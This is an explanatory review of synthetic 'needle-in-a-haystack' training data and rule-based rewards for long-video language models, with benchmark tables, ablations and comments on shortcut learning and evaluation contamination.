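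Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions and answers from the needle's caption, without receiving the video. This keeps the cost down, but the log is then ground truth only for where the clip is, not for what it shows. If a fencer is described as a dancer in the caption, the model learns to make the same mistake.

Many of the questions are multiple-choice, with wrong options based on the haystack's captions, so a model that misses the needle is likely to choose something it did see. But if the haystack shows a man making soup, and three options are about soup while the fourth is about fencing, a model can answer correctly without having seen the fencer. It can rule out everything it saw or pick the odd one out. Taking some of the wrong options from other needles would make this harder.

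Ren and colleagues fine-tuned three open models and tested them on natural long videos. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Frames | Video-MME | MLVU | LVBench | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaVA | 8 | +3.8 | +2.2 | +4.5 | +2.4 |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 24 | +2.8 | +6.1 | +1.4 | +3.3 |
| LongVA | 64 | +3.1 | +5.8 | +3.1 | +1.3 |

All twelve scores rose, by 3.3 points on average. The largest average gain was on MLVU, which includes its own needle tasks, so part of that gain may come from those tasks rather than from transfer to natural content.

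Mantis-Idefics2 scored 45.4% on Video-MME before and 48.2% after training on combined clips. In the most informative control, Ren and colleagues trained it on the original clips without combining them, and it reached only 45.7%. Extra training on the same source material therefore explains little of the gain. The gain didn't come from more frames either, because the model received 24 per video throughout.

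It is less clear how much the needles themselves contributed. Ren and colleagues replaced one type of data at a time with the same number of ordinary training examples. The score was 47.5% without temporal needles, 48.1% without two-part needles, and 47.7% without spatiotemporal needles. These drops are small enough to be noise. VISTA also contains data without needles, such as captions for several clips joined together, and removing that data lowered the score by similar amounts.

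The gains were largest on average for Video-MME's medium-length videos (4 to 15 minutes), although most of the training videos lasted less than three minutes. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because longer videos contain more scene cuts, as their combined videos do. If so, the models may have learned to handle scene changes rather than to search, and the gains would be much smaller on a street recording from a fixed camera.

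Frame sampling can also spoil training data. VideoLLaVA received eight frames per video. If those frames are evenly spaced over a 68-second haystack, they miss a five-second needle about 40% of the time, and training then rewards the model for describing something it never received. A developer should check the log against the sampled frames and drop examples where no frame includes the needle.

### Turning the log into a reward

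He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoSSR*, used reinforcement learning on 30,000 examples that no person or model had labelled. A script made them from ordinary videos, for three tasks:

- **Finding an altered stretch.** The script changes part of the video, for instance by turning it upside down, and the model states when the change starts and ends.
- **Counting inserted shapes.** The script draws circles, rectangles and triangles on a few frames, and the model counts each kind.
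- **Reordering clips.** The script cuts the video into equal pieces and shuffles them, and the model gives the original order.

The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model answer each question several times, eight in this case. A rule gives each answer a reward, and the program calculates its advantage as

(reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

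Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. This often happens when the task is hard and the marking is strict, because every answer gets zero.

He and colleagues therefore give partial credit. For an altered stretch, the reward is the temporal IoU, so an answer that only partly overlaps the stretch still earns something. For each kind of shape, it is

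max(0, 1 − |stated count − true count| ÷ true count),

averaged over the kinds. If the video contains three circles, two rectangles and three triangles, an answer of 3, 1 and 3 earns 0.83. For reordering, the rule adds up how many places each clip is from its correct position and divides by the total for a completely reversed order:

reward = 1 − total displacement ÷ maximum displacement.

With six clips, the maximum displacement is 18. Swapping two neighbouring clips gives a displacement of 2 and a reward of 0.89, while a random order gets 0.35 on average. This reward for guessing does little harm in training, because only the differences between rewards within the group matter. In a test, it would make a useless model look partly competent, and He and colleagues accept only the exact order when they test.

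Partial credit doesn't solve the problem for very long videos. Suppose the altered stretch lasts eight seconds in a two-hour recording and the model guesses eight-second intervals at random. Each guess has about a 0.2% chance of overlapping the altered stretch, so all eight answers in a group earn zero about 98% of the time. A developer could begin with short haystacks and lengthen them as the model improves. In training, He and colleagues used at most 48 frames per video, which they name as a limit on applying their method to long videos.

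### How much the model improved on natural video

The model in *VideoSSR* started as Qwen3-VL-8B. He and colleagues report an average gain of 5.1 points across 17 benchmarks with 48 frames, but one of the 17 is their own VIUBench, which consists of the same three tasks as the training data. The model's score there rose from 19.5 to 51.9. Without VIUBench, the average gain is 3.4 points:

| Benchmarks | Average gain |
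|---|---|
| VIUBench | 32.4 |
| Four on locating events in time | 5.6 |
| Four on general questions, mostly about short videos | 3.6 |
| Four on complex reasoning | 3.4 |
| Four on long videos | 1.0 |

Training therefore raised scores by 32 points on artificial tasks but by only one point on questions about long natural videos. The other averages also depend on a few large gains, such as 14.7 points on QVHighlights, where the model has to locate events, and 7.9 points on VCRBench, which He and colleagues describe as closely related to their reordering task.

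Their separate runs for each task, with 32 frames, show how specific the carry-over is:

| Training data | Video-MME | Charades-STA, temporal IoU | VCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 50.3 | 7.4 |
| Altered stretches only | 64.8 | 53.8 | 4.1 |
| Shapes only | 64.9 | 51.4 | 5.5 |
| Reordering only | 64.8 | 51.0 | 15.9 |
| All three tasks | 65.2 | 52.1 | 10.7 |
| ReWatch | 64.7 | 51.6 | 2.7 |
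| LongVideoReason | 63.6 | 51.7 | 7.1 |

Training on altered stretches helped most with locating events in time, but it lowered the VCRBench score. Training on reordering helped most with VCRBench and did little for locating events.

The last two rows control for the effect of extra training. ReWatch and LongVideoReason are sets of about 30,000 questions about natural videos, with answers produced by AI models. ReWatch raised the Video-MME score by 0.6 points, just over half as much as *VideoSSR* did, and LongVideoReason lowered it. Extra training therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, but *VideoSSR*'s lead over ReWatch is only half a point. *VideoSSR* also tried 14 kinds of alteration and used their results on Video-MME to choose four for training, so its score probably slightly overstates how well the training carries over.

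Extra training can account for more than this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models*, had LongVA answer questions once from the relevant frames and once from frames that lacked some or all of the evidence. They trained it to prefer the first answer, and its Video-MME score rose from 52.6% to 55.1%. When they trained it only to reproduce the first answers, it reached 53.9%, about half the gain. On MLVU, the same control produced almost none of the gain. Without this kind of control, a developer can't tell how much of a gain comes from extra training alone.

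### Training without a splice

Two studies from 2026 trained models on videos with no foreign material, and their results suggest that some carry-over doesn't depend on spotting it. In *MVP*, by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), a script removes two to four frames from a sequence of 15 and mixes them with others from the same video. The model has to choose the missing frames from six candidates and put them in order. A correct frame earns 3 points in the right place and 0.9 in the wrong place. The model also earns a bonus for frames that follow one another correctly but start in the wrong place, and a small reward for using the required answer format.

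After training on 50,000 examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.9% on LongVideoBench with 64 frames, up from 48.0%. A version rewarded only for exact answers reached 53.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on partial credit. The gain on Video-MME was only 0.9 points.

Better formatting could explain such results if the original model often gave the right answer in a form that the script couldn't read. On their training task, Sun and colleagues found that InternVL3.5-8B followed the required format only 31% of the time before training, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B always did. Both models gained about eight points on LongVideoBench, so formatting is unlikely to be the main cause, although the format rates weren't measured on that benchmark. Counting unreadable replies on LongVideoBench before and after training would show how much of the gain came from formatting.

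Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable Temporal Primitives for Video Reasoning via Synthetic Videos*, used no haystack. A program draws moving shapes and records every collision, turn and change of speed, so the log covers everything in the video. In some videos, the model has to follow a hidden object through a series of swaps, as in a shell game. Training began with 7,700 examples, including 1,000 real videos, and continued with reinforcement learning on about 7,000 synthetic ones.

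Video-MME scores rose by 1.1 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and 1.8 for the 8B version. Scores on TOMATO, a benchmark of temporal reasoning, rose by 4.6 and 4.9 points. However, a much larger Qwen model wrote the step-by-step explanations for the synthetic examples in the first stage, so some of the gain may come from imitating that model rather than from the exact log.

### What else the reward can teach

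A reward based on the log reinforces any method that produces the recorded answer. If a developer splices one clip into each street recording and asks when it appears, the model can get the full reward by finding the two cuts, and may never learn to recognise what the clip shows. Distractors spliced in the same way remove this shortcut. The developer should still test the trained model on recordings without cuts, where looking for them would not help.

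The reward can also discourage a model from reporting that something is absent. Every *VideoSSR* video for the first task contains an altered stretch, so answering "there is none" would earn zero, while a random interval has some chance of overlapping the right one. A model trained this way may become more inclined to give a time when asked when a red car passes, even if none does. Mixing in unaltered videos and rewarding the model for saying that nothing has changed would counter this. This works well for upside-down footage, which rarely occurs naturally, but less well for inserted objects, because the haystack could already contain them.

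### When the test has the same form as the training

The 8B model in *VideoSSR* scored 30.5 for locating altered stretches in VIUBench before training and 76.2 after, compared with 60.8 for GPT-5. The higher score doesn't show that the model now understands video better than GPT-5, though someone who saw only the scores might think so.

VIUBench shows the same effect in a model trained by another group. VideoJigsaw-7B, which was trained to reorder clips, scored 12.7 on reordering, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.3. On locating altered stretches, VideoJigsaw-7B scored 2.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 8.1. If the benchmark had tested only reordering, VideoJigsaw-7B would have seemed far better.

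If a model has trained on the same kind of question that a test uses, the test is no longer independent of that training, even with new videos and new needles. The score used to sample the model's wider ability, but now it partly reflects training on this specific task. A search for leaked questions wouldn't detect the problem, because the model hasn't memorised any answers. Any earlier estimate of carry-over is also out of date, and the developer needs a new one.

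Developers can keep at least one type of needle out of training and use it only for testing. For example, they can train a model on spliced clips and test it on objects edited into existing frames. This test shows whether the model has learned more than one format, but only tests on natural video can show whether its claims about natural video have become more reliable. Anyone comparing models from different companies also needs to know which ones trained on needles, and companies don't always publish that.

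### Claims that the log can't reward

An insertion log can be used to reward correct answers about the presence, time, order and number of the inserted things, but it doesn't record causes, such as why a cyclist braked. The reward used by Sun and colleagues checks only which frames the model chose and in what order, though they present their method as a way to strengthen causal understanding. They acknowledge that the reward doesn't guide the model to explain causes. On Video-Holmes, a benchmark of complex reasoning, their three models gained 2.5, 0.1 and 1.6 points with 64 frames.

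Training a model to summarize is no easier. *VISTA* includes training examples for describing a whole video, but Gemini wrote those descriptions by merging the captions of the separate clips, so no log guarantees that they are accurate. Rewarding the model for mentioning every needle would make its summaries worse.

The log of inserted needles isn't enough to verify that something is absent from a video, because it doesn't list what was already in the original recording. Unless someone watched that recording first to check, rewarding the model for answering "no red car passes" would sometimes teach it a false answer.

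Developers who train on natural long videos still use human annotators. For *VideoTemp-o3* (2026), annotators checked the answers and evidence intervals, corrected errors and removed ambiguous cases. *TimeSearch-R* (2025) used automatically generated questions about natural videos, and added manual annotation because some of the questions might be unanswerable or have wrong answers.

The labels can be worth the effort. *LoopSeek* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a search system on natural videos with marked evidence. It used only questions that the answering model got right from the evidence, but not from the question alone or from the rest of the video. With 32 frames chosen by this system, an unchanged Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 63.9% on five long-video benchmarks, compared with 53.5% for evenly spaced frames. That gain comes from giving the model better frames rather than training it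 to read them, so it isn't directly comparable with the gains from needle training.
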